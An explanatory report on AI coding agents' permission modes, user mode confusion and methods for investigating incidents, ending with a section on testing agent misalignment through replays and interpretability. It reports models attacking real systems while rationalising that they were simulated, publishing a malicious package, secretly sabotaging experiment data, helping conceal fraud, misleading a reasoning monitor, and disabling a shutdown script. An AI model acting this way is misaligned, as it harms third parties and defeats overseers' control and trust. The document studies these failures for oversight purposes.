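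Users usually can't tell from the screen which kind of limit they have, which is a large part of why complaints like those on Cursor's forum are hard to interpret. The user sees changed files in a session they thought was for planning, whether a bug caused the plan to start or the agent worked around a refusal.

### Credentials and look-alike systems

A permission mode determines whether Claude Code asks before an action, but not what the action can reach once it runs. Developers often keep access keys in a project file called .env, and auto mode by default lets Claude read that file and send each key to the service it belongs to. The status bar shows the mode but no information about the keys. The user may think the agent is confined to one folder, even though a key in that folder could give it access to a remote database.

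Codex has narrower default permissions. On the user's own machine, its commands have no network access unless the user allows it, so a key to a remote service is of little use. In the cloud version, Codex removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. But a user who turns on the network to let the agent install a package may also make every key in the folder usable without thinking about it.

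It can also be unclear which system a key gives access to. A test database and a production database may have the same tables and accept the same commands, and differ only in their address. Masad said that Replit's agent had been working in development when it deleted the production data. Claude Code's auto mode blocks production deployments and migrations by default, but the reviewing model has to recognise production first. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, the reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions. Anthropic removes them so that hostile text in a file or web page can't manipulate the reviewer, but this means the reviewer also wouldn't see real customer records in a query result.

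Administrators can give the reviewer the names of sensitive systems. If they haven't, and nothing in the command indicates that the target is sensitive, the user, the agent and the reviewer could all make the same mistake. An investigator therefore shouldn't treat their agreement as evidence that the target looked safe.

### What a summary removes

After Claude Code summarises a long session, it reloads most of its startup instructions. According to Anthropic, however, instruction files in sub-folders and rules that apply only to certain files go into the summary with everything else. Both enter the conversation only when Claude opens or edits a matching file.

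A developer might put "don't change anything here" in a sub-folder's CLAUDE.md, the file in which projects keep standing instructions for Claude. After the conversation is summarized, the developer can still see the rule in that file and believe the agent is working under it, when the agent may have only a paraphrase of it, or nothing. Moving the rule to the project's main instruction file avoids this. Running /context lists the instruction files that have loaded, but a user has to suspect a problem before running it.

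This is harder to notice because Claude Code summarises automatically, sometimes while a conversation sits idle. An optional setting also adds a choice to the plan approval menu that approves the plan and clears the planning conversation. This would probably remove any limit that the user mentioned while planning but the agent didn't copy into the plan.

### Sub-agents

A sub-agent is a second agent that the main one starts for part of a task. Users can write a file that defines one, with its own instructions, tools and permission mode. They would naturally expect that mode to apply, but Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code ignores it when the main session is in auto, accept-edits or bypass mode. This is the usual case, since sessions now normally start in auto mode. If someone set a code reviewer to plan mode in its file, tested it in a Manual session and then used it in an auto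 session, plan mode would apply in the test but not in the later session. The sub-agent does stay in plan mode if the main session is in plan mode.

A sub-agent without editing tools can still change files if it has shell access, so removing those tools doesn't necessarily make it read-only. Some sub-agents also lack instructions the user might assume they have. The built-in ones for exploring and planning start without the project's CLAUDE.md, so they don't receive rules written only there.

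In Codex, sub-agents inherit the session's sandbox, and a user can mark an individual sub-agent as read-only. But according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, permission changes the user makes during a session override the defaults in a sub-agent's file. A developer who loosens the main session's permissions for one step may also loosen them for the read-only sub-agent that Codex starts next.

Approvals can also mislead users. A Codex sub-agent can ask for permission while the user is looking at a different thread, although the prompt names the thread it came from. In Claude Code, if the user approves a background sub-agent's request for the session, the approval also applies to the main conversation. The user may think they have approved one kind of command for that sub-agent only.

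Documentation can mislead users about an agent's permissions. *Claude Dynamic Workflows Use Incorrect Permissions*, a report by the security company PromptArmor, found that sub-agents started by one Claude feature ran in the session's mode, although the documentation said they always ran in accept-edits mode. In a bypass session, such a sub-agent could run any shell command without asking. A user who had read the documentation could reasonably think that the agent had broken out of its limits, when the software had never imposed them.

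### Stop commands

In an ordinary Claude Code conversation, pressing Esc interrupts the agent. When a background sub-agent is asking for permission, Esc refuses that one action and the sub-agent continues. In agent view, a screen that lists several sessions, Esc returns the user to the shell, and Anthropic notes that the sessions keep running. In the command-line version of Cognition's coding agent Devin, Esc also interrupts a working agent, but if the user is viewing a sub-agent, Esc only returns them to a list, and they have to press x to cancel the sub-agent.

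Unlike the driver in Degani's cruise control example, these users do see different screens. But someone trying to stop a deletion is unlikely to read the screen carefully and may leave believing they stopped it. If more files then disappear, they will report that the agent ignored a stop command.

An agent's work may also continue after the agent stops. In Claude Code, a background sub-agent can leave a shell command running after its turn ends, so something may still be happening when the conversation is quiet. New restrictions can also take effect late. If a user adds a deny rule while Claude is working, it applies from the next action and doesn't stop a command that has already started. In versions before 2.1.234, according to Anthropic, the rule took effect only after the whole turn had finished. An investigator would need the version number to know whether an action taken a minute after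 the user added the rule violated it.

### What users approve, interrupt and correct

These features matter less if users watch their agents closely, but users seem to react mostly after the agent has finished, though they do so often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. A language model classified the pushback, and the developers were early adopters who installed a tool to publish their sessions, so they may supervise more actively than most users.

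Users often seem to approve agent actions automatically. Anthropic's engineers, explaining why they built auto mode, wrote that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This could mean that people click without reading, or that most prompts concern harmless commands. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% as they gained experience. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to intervening when something looks wrong, which works only if they can notice the problem.

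None of these figures measures whether users knew what mode their agent was in. Baumann and colleagues labeled each prompt's purpose, whether the user pushed back, how well the session went and the type of user, but not what the user believed about the agent's permissions. McCain and colleagues recorded how people used their settings, but a user can leave automatic approval on by choice or because they forgot it was on.

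The available evidence about users' beliefs comes mostly from people who discovered a mistake and wrote about it, like Ronacher, who had assumed that plan mode made the tools read-only. These accounts show that such beliefs exist, but not how common they are. Baumann and colleagues cite one study that compared confidence with results. It found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code while feeling more confident that it was secure. But this finding is about code quality, and a person could overrate their code and still know exactly what their agent may access.

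### Is human oversight only nominal?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in charge of an agent often gives only the appearance of supervision. To intervene usefully, they say, that person must know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies tend to supply the means of intervention, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The user can then become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others shaped.

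Passi and Singh use an earlier study to show how much there can be to observe. Researchers in that study asked a system of five cooperating agents which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words. Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies, and it returned numbers within the accepted range. The scientists discovered only when they reviewed its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

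The SWE-chat figures are evidence against the broadest version of this argument. Users pushed back after almost half of their prompts, so they were supervising the agent, and the rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code. They rarely interrupted the agent, but that isn't good evidence of inattention. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half, so users often had little time to interrupt and could wait for the turn to finish.

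The argument is stronger for actions that nobody can undo. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for a badly written function, which the developer can change or discard, but it would not have restored a deleted database. Correction also depends on the user noticing a problem, and the biologists would have missed the one in their case if they had checked only the output. The laboratory is a single case, chosen because scientists care about method, so we can't infer from it how often this happens elsewhere.

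Passi and Singh's first condition, knowledge, matters most for mode confusion, but the logs contain little evidence about it. A user can correct an agent twenty times in an afternoon and still be wrong about whether it has credentials for the production database. The corrections would look like active supervision in the logs, and neither the user nor anyone reading the logs would have a reason to question the user's belief until the agent used the credentials.

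## How can an investigator establish what the user believed?

An activity log doesn't record what the user believed, so an investigator has to infer it from what the user could see, what they said and did before they discovered the damage, and what other people in the same position believe. The main obstacle is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was because one knows the outcome. Woods and Sarter describe reviewers of aviation incidents who know how the flight ended and ask how the crew could have missed the critical piece of information. An investigator who knows that an agent deleted a folder can easily make the same mistake and ask how the user could have missed "auto" in the status bar.

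The bias affects users too. Someone who has just lost their files may sincerely remember checking the mode because checking it now seems obviously important. They may also want to blame the agent, and the agent's maker may want to blame them.

The five steps below combine methods from accident investigation and human factors research to help establish what the user believed. Their order limits how much knowledge of the outcome can bias the evidence.

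### Reconstructing the session

The investigator first uses recordings to rebuild the timeline, including the user's messages, mode changes, approvals and the agent's actions. It helps to work forward from the start of the session, because working backward from the deletion tends to pick out only the events that led to it, and each then looks like a warning the user ignored.

Times recorded by different systems need to be compared carefully. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), a US car safety regulator's decision about Tesla crashes, compares two recordings of the same crash. One stored the car's speed five times a second with a delay of up to 200 milliseconds, while the other stored it once a second with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. An agent can edit a file within a second of a mode change, so a similar mismatch between two logs could reverse their apparent order.

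The second step is to list what was on the screen at each moment. A log may record that a session was in auto mode without recording whether the label was visible, so the investigator may have to install the same software version and replay the session in a window of the same size. The list should include everything that was visible, because a label is easier to miss beside 200 lines of scrolling output. A complete list makes it harder to assume that the user saw the one item that later turned out to matter. Even a visible label doesn't prove that the user noticed it, just as the green box didn't prove that pilots had noticed it.

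### Interviewing the user before they see the log

The third step is to interview the user before they see the log. A suitable format is the critical decision method, in which the interviewer asks about one real, unusual event and how the person made decisions during it. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein, a psychologist, developed the method in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, in a project with firefighting crew commanders.

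In AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a US health agency's guide to a closely related interview method, the person first describes the incident from beginning to end. The interviewer then builds a timeline of physical events, such as an alarm, and of what the person thought and perceived at the time, and asks in detail about selected points. *Interview guide*, a published list of prompts for incident interviews, covers the cues people noticed, how they expected events to develop, and when their expectations changed.

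For an agent incident, good questions to ask the user would be "What did you expect to find when you came back from lunch?" and "What did you think would happen after you sent that message?" A question like "Did you know it was in auto mode?" reveals what the investigator thinks went wrong.

Users who have read the log can no longer separate what they remember from what they have worked out. If the log shows that someone pressed Shift+Tab at 14:02, the user may say "I must have pressed it", which sounds like a memory but adds no evidence beyond the log. The investigator can wait until a second interview to show them the log, then note which parts of their account change. Klein and his colleagues designed the method to draw out what experts know, not to detect false memories or lies, so even a careful interview needs checking against other evidence.

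### Comparing expectations with the machine

In the fourth step, the investigator compares each expectation with the machine's actual state at that moment. For permission modes, formally comparing the user's mental model with the software's rules can identify where they differ.

The best evidence is usually what the user wrote before discovering the damage, because knowledge of the outcome can't have influenced it. If the session switched to auto mode at 14:02 and the user wrote "add a section on testing to the plan" at 14:05, they probably thought they were still planning. The user's other actions are also evidence, since someone who believes an agent can only write proposals has little reason to make a backup before stepping away.

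The investigator should write down in advance what evidence would count against mode confusion. Otherwise almost any behaviour can seem to fit that explanation, and it becomes circular in the way that de Boer and Dekker criticise.

### Testing other users

The last step is to put other users in the same situation and see whether they form the same belief. The questionnaire that Mauro and colleagues gave to pilots is a partial model. Many of the pilots couldn't explain the events it described. Only eight said they knew little about aircraft automation, so the events were difficult even for pilots who considered themselves well informed.

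But pilots learned from the questionnaire what had gone wrong, so hindsight could have affected their answers. To avoid this, an investigator should show the session to people with similar experience to the user, stop just before the first edit, and ask which mode is on and what the agent can do next. These participants shouldn't know that anything will go wrong. If most of them make the same mistake as the user, the user's account becomes more credible and the interface is probably at fault. If none of them do, the user may still have been distracted.

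Researchers already use a technique like this in simulators. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays, and asks participants what is happening and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares their answers with the simulator's actual state. SAGAT suits simulation because participants answer immediately, before they know how the scenario ends. An investigator can't freeze a past incident, and the original user knows the outcome by the time of the interview.

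SAGAT therefore belongs in this last step, with new participants. The experimenter should replay the recorded session, since a live agent might act differently than it did in the original session. It also helps to ask about things other than the mode, or participants will start watching the mode more closely than the original user did.

### Applying the steps to the plan-only complaint

Suppose again that a user complains, "I had the agent in plan-only mode and it edited my files." These findings would count for or against the user having been confused about the mode:

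| Step | For confusion | Against confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | The session left plan mode shortly before the first edit | Plan mode was on during every edit |
| Screen | The new mode appeared only in a small label | The user had to answer a prompt that named the new mode |
| Interview | The user expected to come back to a written proposal | The user remembers switching modes and objects only to which files changed |
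| Comparison | After the switch, the user kept asking for changes to the plan | After the switch, the user told the agent to continue editing |
| Other users | Most think that plan mode is still on | Nearly all notice the switch |

The timeline is the best place to start, but it is rarely enough on its own. If plan mode was on throughout, the user was right about which mode was active but may have wrongly believed that it blocked edits. The interview and the test with other users can help establish whether the user believed this. If the session had left plan mode, the user might have known and forgotten to mention it.

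If the same user had also typed "don't change anything yet", an investigator would need to test the agent itself to find out whether it disregarded that message.

### Drivers who said the car sped up by itself

Car safety investigators have dealt with a similar dispute for decades. Drivers report that a car accelerated while they were braking, and the main alternative explanation is pedal misapplication, meaning that they pressed the accelerator by mistake. That is a mistake about which pedal they pressed rather than about the car's mode, but here too a driver's sincere account is consistent with either explanation.

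Until March 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relied on physical evidence, service records and testimony, which often left the driver's actions unclear. It then obtained equipment for reading the event data recorders in Toyotas. These devices can store speed, engine speed and pedal use for the last few seconds before a crash. NHTSA (2011) reports the results of 58 inspections:

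| Finding | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Pedal misapplication | 39 |
| Not a case of unintended acceleration | 12 |
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |

In 29 of the 39 misapplication cases, the recorder showed no braking, and in another six it showed braking only in about the last second. One driver who hit stopped cars said she had pressed the brake, felt the car speed up, and pressed harder. The recorder showed the accelerator going from idle to almost full, with no braking. Her account was probably accurate except for which pedal she was pressing, because pressing the accelerator harder would have made the car speed up as she described.

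The data also supported one driver's account. A man in a Lexus said the car kept going after he released the accelerator, even though he was braking, at one point with both feet. The recorder showed continuous braking while the accelerator stayed pressed. Dirt patterns in the footwell then helped investigators work out how a floor mat had trapped the accelerator.

Toyota had supplied the readers and still called them prototypes, so NHTSA checked their output against independent instruments on a test track and against the physical evidence from each crash.

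We can't infer from the 39 cases what share of all complaints came from driver error. NHTSA's search found 2,203 complaints about Toyotas with suitable recorders, but only 579 involved a crash. Braking or accelerating without an impact doesn't trigger the recorder, so there would be no data to check the account of a driver who stopped in time. NHTSA also favoured recent crashes in places its staff could easily reach.

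NHTSA separately asked NASA whether Toyota's electronic throttle could be responsible. NASA engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software code and tested six cars from owners who had complained (*Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, 2011). They found that the throttle could theoretically open without leaving a fault code if a specific pair of electrical failures occurred in the pedal sensors, or if the software malfunctioned in a way the monitoring system missed. They found no evidence that either had caused the reported events, but added that this "does not mean it could not occur". They didn't study the integrity of the recorder data, so the findings about drivers' pedal use depend on NHTSA's own checks.

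NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) concludes that pedal misapplication was the most likely cause when a car accelerated from a standstill or low speed and the driver said the brakes didn't work. But it attributes the few long, high-speed incidents mainly to trapped pedals. Toyota had already recalled more than seven million vehicles for trapped or sticking pedals. An investigator who dismissed every complaint as driver error would have missed these more dangerous cases.

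### The Tesla recordings

In 2021, NHTSA denied a petition to recall Teslas for sudden acceleration after concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The agency reviewed 217 crashes and had recorder, log or video data for 118 of them. In 97% of the relevant crashes with log data, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way. According to the brake data, drivers did not brake in 90% of crashes and braked less than a second before impact in the rest.

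In one of these crashes, a driver said she had stopped and was waiting for the garage door to open fully when her car surged forward. Video showed that the car never stopped and that the garage doors stayed closed. The log showed the accelerator going from 0% to 88% in about a second, followed by late braking.

The crash recorder did not capture that braking. Recorder reports for the Model 3 also showed acceleration with the wrong sign, so a car that was speeding up appeared to be slowing down. An outside analyst, Ronald Belt, used the reversed figures to support a theory that a faulty switch made the brake pedal act like an accelerator. NHTSA noticed that the figures contradicted the recorded speed, and Tesla confirmed the error and corrected it.

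Two records can also agree because they share a source. Tesla's log and crash recorder both receive the pedal position from the same electronics, so a fault there could affect both. NHTSA replied that the pedal has two independent sensors and that a separate processor checks them and cuts power if they disagree. Service histories for 204 vehicles showed only two faults in the relevant components, and in both cases the system had cut power as designed. This is a fairly strong answer, although much of the design information came from Tesla.

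Pedal data can show that a driver pressed the accelerator but not why. About half the crashes occurred in the driver's first six months with the car, which might suggest that these drivers were unfamiliar with it, but NHTSA doesn't say how many Tesla drivers were that new. In 2026, NHTSA rejected another petition that argued Tesla's controls make pedal mix-ups more likely. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the agency found very few relevant incidents and no evidence of a defect.

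One crash in the 2021 review may have been closer to mode confusion. The car had stopped at a red light with its adaptive cruise control on, then moved unexpectedly. NHTSA classified the crash as unrelated to sudden acceleration and didn't report what the driver believed about the cruise control.

### The Post Office Horizon case

In the UK, trust in a faulty record led to wrongful convictions. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The postmasters who ran those branches soon complained that it produced false data. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall, meaning that a branch had less money than its accounts showed. Recounting the cash couldn't reveal whether money was missing or the accounts were wrong.

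According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that didn't exist. Some Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, but the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office used Horizon data to prosecute postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales. Prosecutors treated the losses as real and argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain them.

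The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted and many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The inquiry has not yet published its remaining volumes, in which its chair has promised to set out the evidence about what employees knew.

About 555 claimants sued the Post Office, and the High Court largely vindicated them in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), a summary by barristers, reports that the court found Horizon "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010. The claimants blamed both software faults and the way they had been trained to use the system. Some shortfalls could therefore have come from users' honest mistakes, a possibility the prosecutors' explanation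 also left out.

Comparing users might have exposed the problem much earlier. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived and kept complaining for years. Repeated reports of the same problem from different branches should have prompted the Post Office to test the software. NHTSA tested Toyota's readers before relying on them, but the Post Office insisted that its own system was right.

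An agent's activity log also usually comes from the company whose product is under suspicion. In the case of the 50 unexpected files in Cursor, an investigator who trusted the conversation record would conclude that the user had sent the message to implement the plan and forgotten, despite a similar report from another user. But the record shows only that the software registered an instruction under the user's name, which doesn't prove that a person gave it. A record from outside Cursor, such as the computer's log of when its screen was locked, might show whether anyone was there to send the message.

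## How can an investigator test whether the agent was misaligned?

An investigator can return a language model to an earlier point in a recorded session, change one fact, and see whether it acts differently. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's investigation of why its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests in 2026. The company published two explanations about six weeks apart, and the second withdrew part of the first.

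### Operators who were wrong about their own set-up

An outside firm called Irregular built the tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's machine. Claude's prompt described an offline simulation, but the test machines were online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

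Much like a user who is wrong about a permission mode, the operators were mistaken about what their agent could reach. They passed the mistake on to Claude, and nothing in the prompt limited where it could look for the data. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic asked its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply if the set-up turns out to be wrong, rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access").

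The July report described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model. It argued from the models' own reasoning text that they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. One of the three models stopped its attack after recognising a real company, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that newer models behave better.

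Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reached a harsher conclusion, finding two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

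The September report still names the configuration error as the immediate cause. The operators' false belief explains how Claude came to be on the real internet, but an investigator needs to explain separately why Claude continued as evidence mounted that the system was real.

### Reading the chain of thought

In the most serious of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. At one point it wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that uploading to the real registry would be a real attack and not okay, then decided, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated.

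In July, passages like this supported the innocent explanation. But a model that was rationalising would produce the same text, so the text alone isn't enough to decide. Models also leave some of what influences their actions out of their reasoning. Anthropic found that the reasoning could even mislead its own safeguards. An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions. A human investigator could likewise review the actions before reading the reasoning.

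Reasoning that incriminates an agent is somewhat better evidence than reasoning that excuses it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated research laboratory in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, then secretly replaced its data with zeros. The model had reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team and that it should "intervene subtly". This is hard to read as an honest mistake, although the model may have suspected a test.

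Lynch and colleagues examine the model's reasoning text, the alternatives it had, and what it did in similar runs. In another of their scenarios, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors with a notice and never mentioned in its reasoning that it was helping to conceal fraud. In a similar run, it recognised that the same notice would mislead investors and refused to send it. So the model could notice the problem, but this doesn't prove that it did in the first run.

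### Could the agent have recognised the facts?

To test whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, by itself, to a separate copy of the model and asked which kind of system it came from. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of actions, described it as simulated in 72%, and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

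The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original was busy with a task. The copies also saw the outputs without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Someone who trusts that statement has good reason to doubt that a realistic website is real, especially since security exercises often include realistic details.

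That reason should weaken as evidence of a real system accumulates, though. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that the system was simulated, and each new sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs were independent, seven of them would multiply the odds of a real system by 2⁷ = 128, making it more likely than a simulated one. The signs aren't independent, because a very good replica would produce many of them together. But Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether the internet it could reach was real.

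An internal research model in another of the incidents did run such tests and still reached the wrong answer. In its reasoning, the model counted 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while separate copies of the model counted 66%. This smaller gap is a fairer comparison because the model was actively considering the question.

### Asking the agent afterwards

Researchers can also cut a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question from a human, and collect many answers from the agent. These answers are more informative than the apology that Cursor's agent wrote for its user, because researchers can ask the same question at different points and see how the answers change.

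Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the share was about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package more than a thousand actions later. The share should have risen, because the model had seen more evidence by then. It also jumped back to about 40% after the software summarised the conversation for the second time, which suggests that the answers depended a lot on what was in the context.

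Some answers contradicted each other. When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled back in 7%. It acknowledged harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

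The wording of a question matters as much when questioning an agent as when interviewing a user. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation. Researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and every answer conceded that it did not. This follow-up was leading, so the answers to it are weak evidence of what the model would have concluded unprompted.

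A model's answers can also differ from its actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had an incident while testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI staff had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection can't explain what happened.

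Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the most serious of these runs in a simulation. They stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, and edited the summary the model was working from. Each edit added information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

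Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, because the researchers found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

These models may know about the harm and disregard it, or they may hardly consider it until the question draws their attention to it. The difference may not matter to a user whose files are gone, but it affects the remedy, because a well-timed reminder would help in the second case and might not in the first. Inattention is a less plausible explanation for the three attacks carried out despite an explicit prohibition. In one of them, Mythos 5 reasoned about the contradictory statements in its summary before going ahead.

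### Looking at the model's internal activity

Anthropic used two interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside the model as it produces text. A natural language autoencoder turns the model's internal activity into a short written description, and a template lens measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them, the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The sentences that called the environment simulated expressed no doubt, but the second tool found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in them, compared with 8.2% in a control sample.

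These results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. The autoencoder's descriptions can be made up. It described some of Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. The company treats the findings as inconclusive on their own. Outside investigators usually can't use such tools on a commercial model because they have no access to its internals.

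### Replaying the session with edited evidence

Resampling means running the model again from a point in the recorded session, often after editing what it can see. A second model usually simulates the computer's responses realistically, so that nothing reaches a real system. The investigator compares how often the model takes the harmful action with and without the edit.

Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 session from action 67, when the model was about to commit to the upload, and added signs of a real system such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The added evidence also made no significant difference to its actions in an earlier part of the session.

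When researchers asked Mythos 5 at the end of these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of its answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% without the added evidence, and the error bars overlap. This makes it less certain that the model knew the facts and didn't care. It may have written that the target looked real while giving that possibility little weight. That is still reckless, because a serious possibility that the target is real is enough reason not to publish malicious software.

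A blunt notice worked much better. When researchers added a line saying that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Researchers also inserted a message from the user restricting the model to the systems that its task named. Its effect depended on how recently the model had read it:

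| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the context after three turns, and the model's compliance shows that it could understand the reminder, yet the model mostly carried on. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. The same effect may occur in much more ordinary incidents, such as when an agent edits a file ten minutes after the user wrote "don't change anything yet". The agent might well have obeyed if the user had repeated the instruction at the right moment.

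Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It had recognised from the start that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so further proof that the company was real had little effect. Information about permission did:

| What researchers added | Any action against the company | Writing data, bypassing logins or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
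| A registration record for a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operators prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have been mistaken about its authorisation, and it mostly respected a limit once it could see one. But the mistake was careless, because the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the unedited replays.

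Replays also changed the interpretation of the internal research model that had stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good behaviour that had encouraged Anthropic in July was probably luck. The model always backed off when researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the target was real, and never did when they replaced the target's name with a fictional one.

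Another edit gave this model a command for ending the task, without penalty, if its environment had failed. With that command available, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its original target, so the lack of an exit was a large part of why it had persisted. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later and has studied less, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command for doing so was broken. Persistence is weaker evidence of disregard if the agent had no working way to stop.

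Sometimes an ordinary log already contains a version of this experiment. When a permission check blocks an action and gives the reason, the agent's next step shows how it responds to a clear limit. Anthropic tested how these sessions would have gone with Claude Code's auto mode reviewing them. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action.

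### From replays to a verdict

Let *p₀* be the share of replays in which the agent takes the harmful action when it sees the original record, and *p₁* the share after the investigator clarifies the instruction or the facts. If *p₁* falls to nearly zero, the agent was probably confused. If *p₁* stays close to *p₀*, a lack of clarity doesn't explain the behaviour, which more likely comes from a disposition.

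For the plan-only complaint, an investigator could try these edits:

| Edit to the record | If the file edits stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "let's use it" with "put that heading in the plan" | The request was ambiguous | The wording doesn't explain the edits |
| Repeat the planning reminder just before the first edit | The reminder had lost its effect | The agent edits despite a fresh limit |
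| Change "could not write file" to "not allowed in plan mode" | The agent took a prohibition for a technical fault | It works around a limit it can read |
| Delete a suspicious line from the project's documentation | The line steered the agent | The line was not the cause |

The investigator would need to run each version many times. If the original record leads to edits in only 2% of replays, seeing no edits in 20 runs of another version proves very little.

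A dispute about shutdown resistance is the best-known case where clarification seemed to make the behaviour disappear. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script so they could finish. In the first results, OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs despite being told to allow itself to be shut down.

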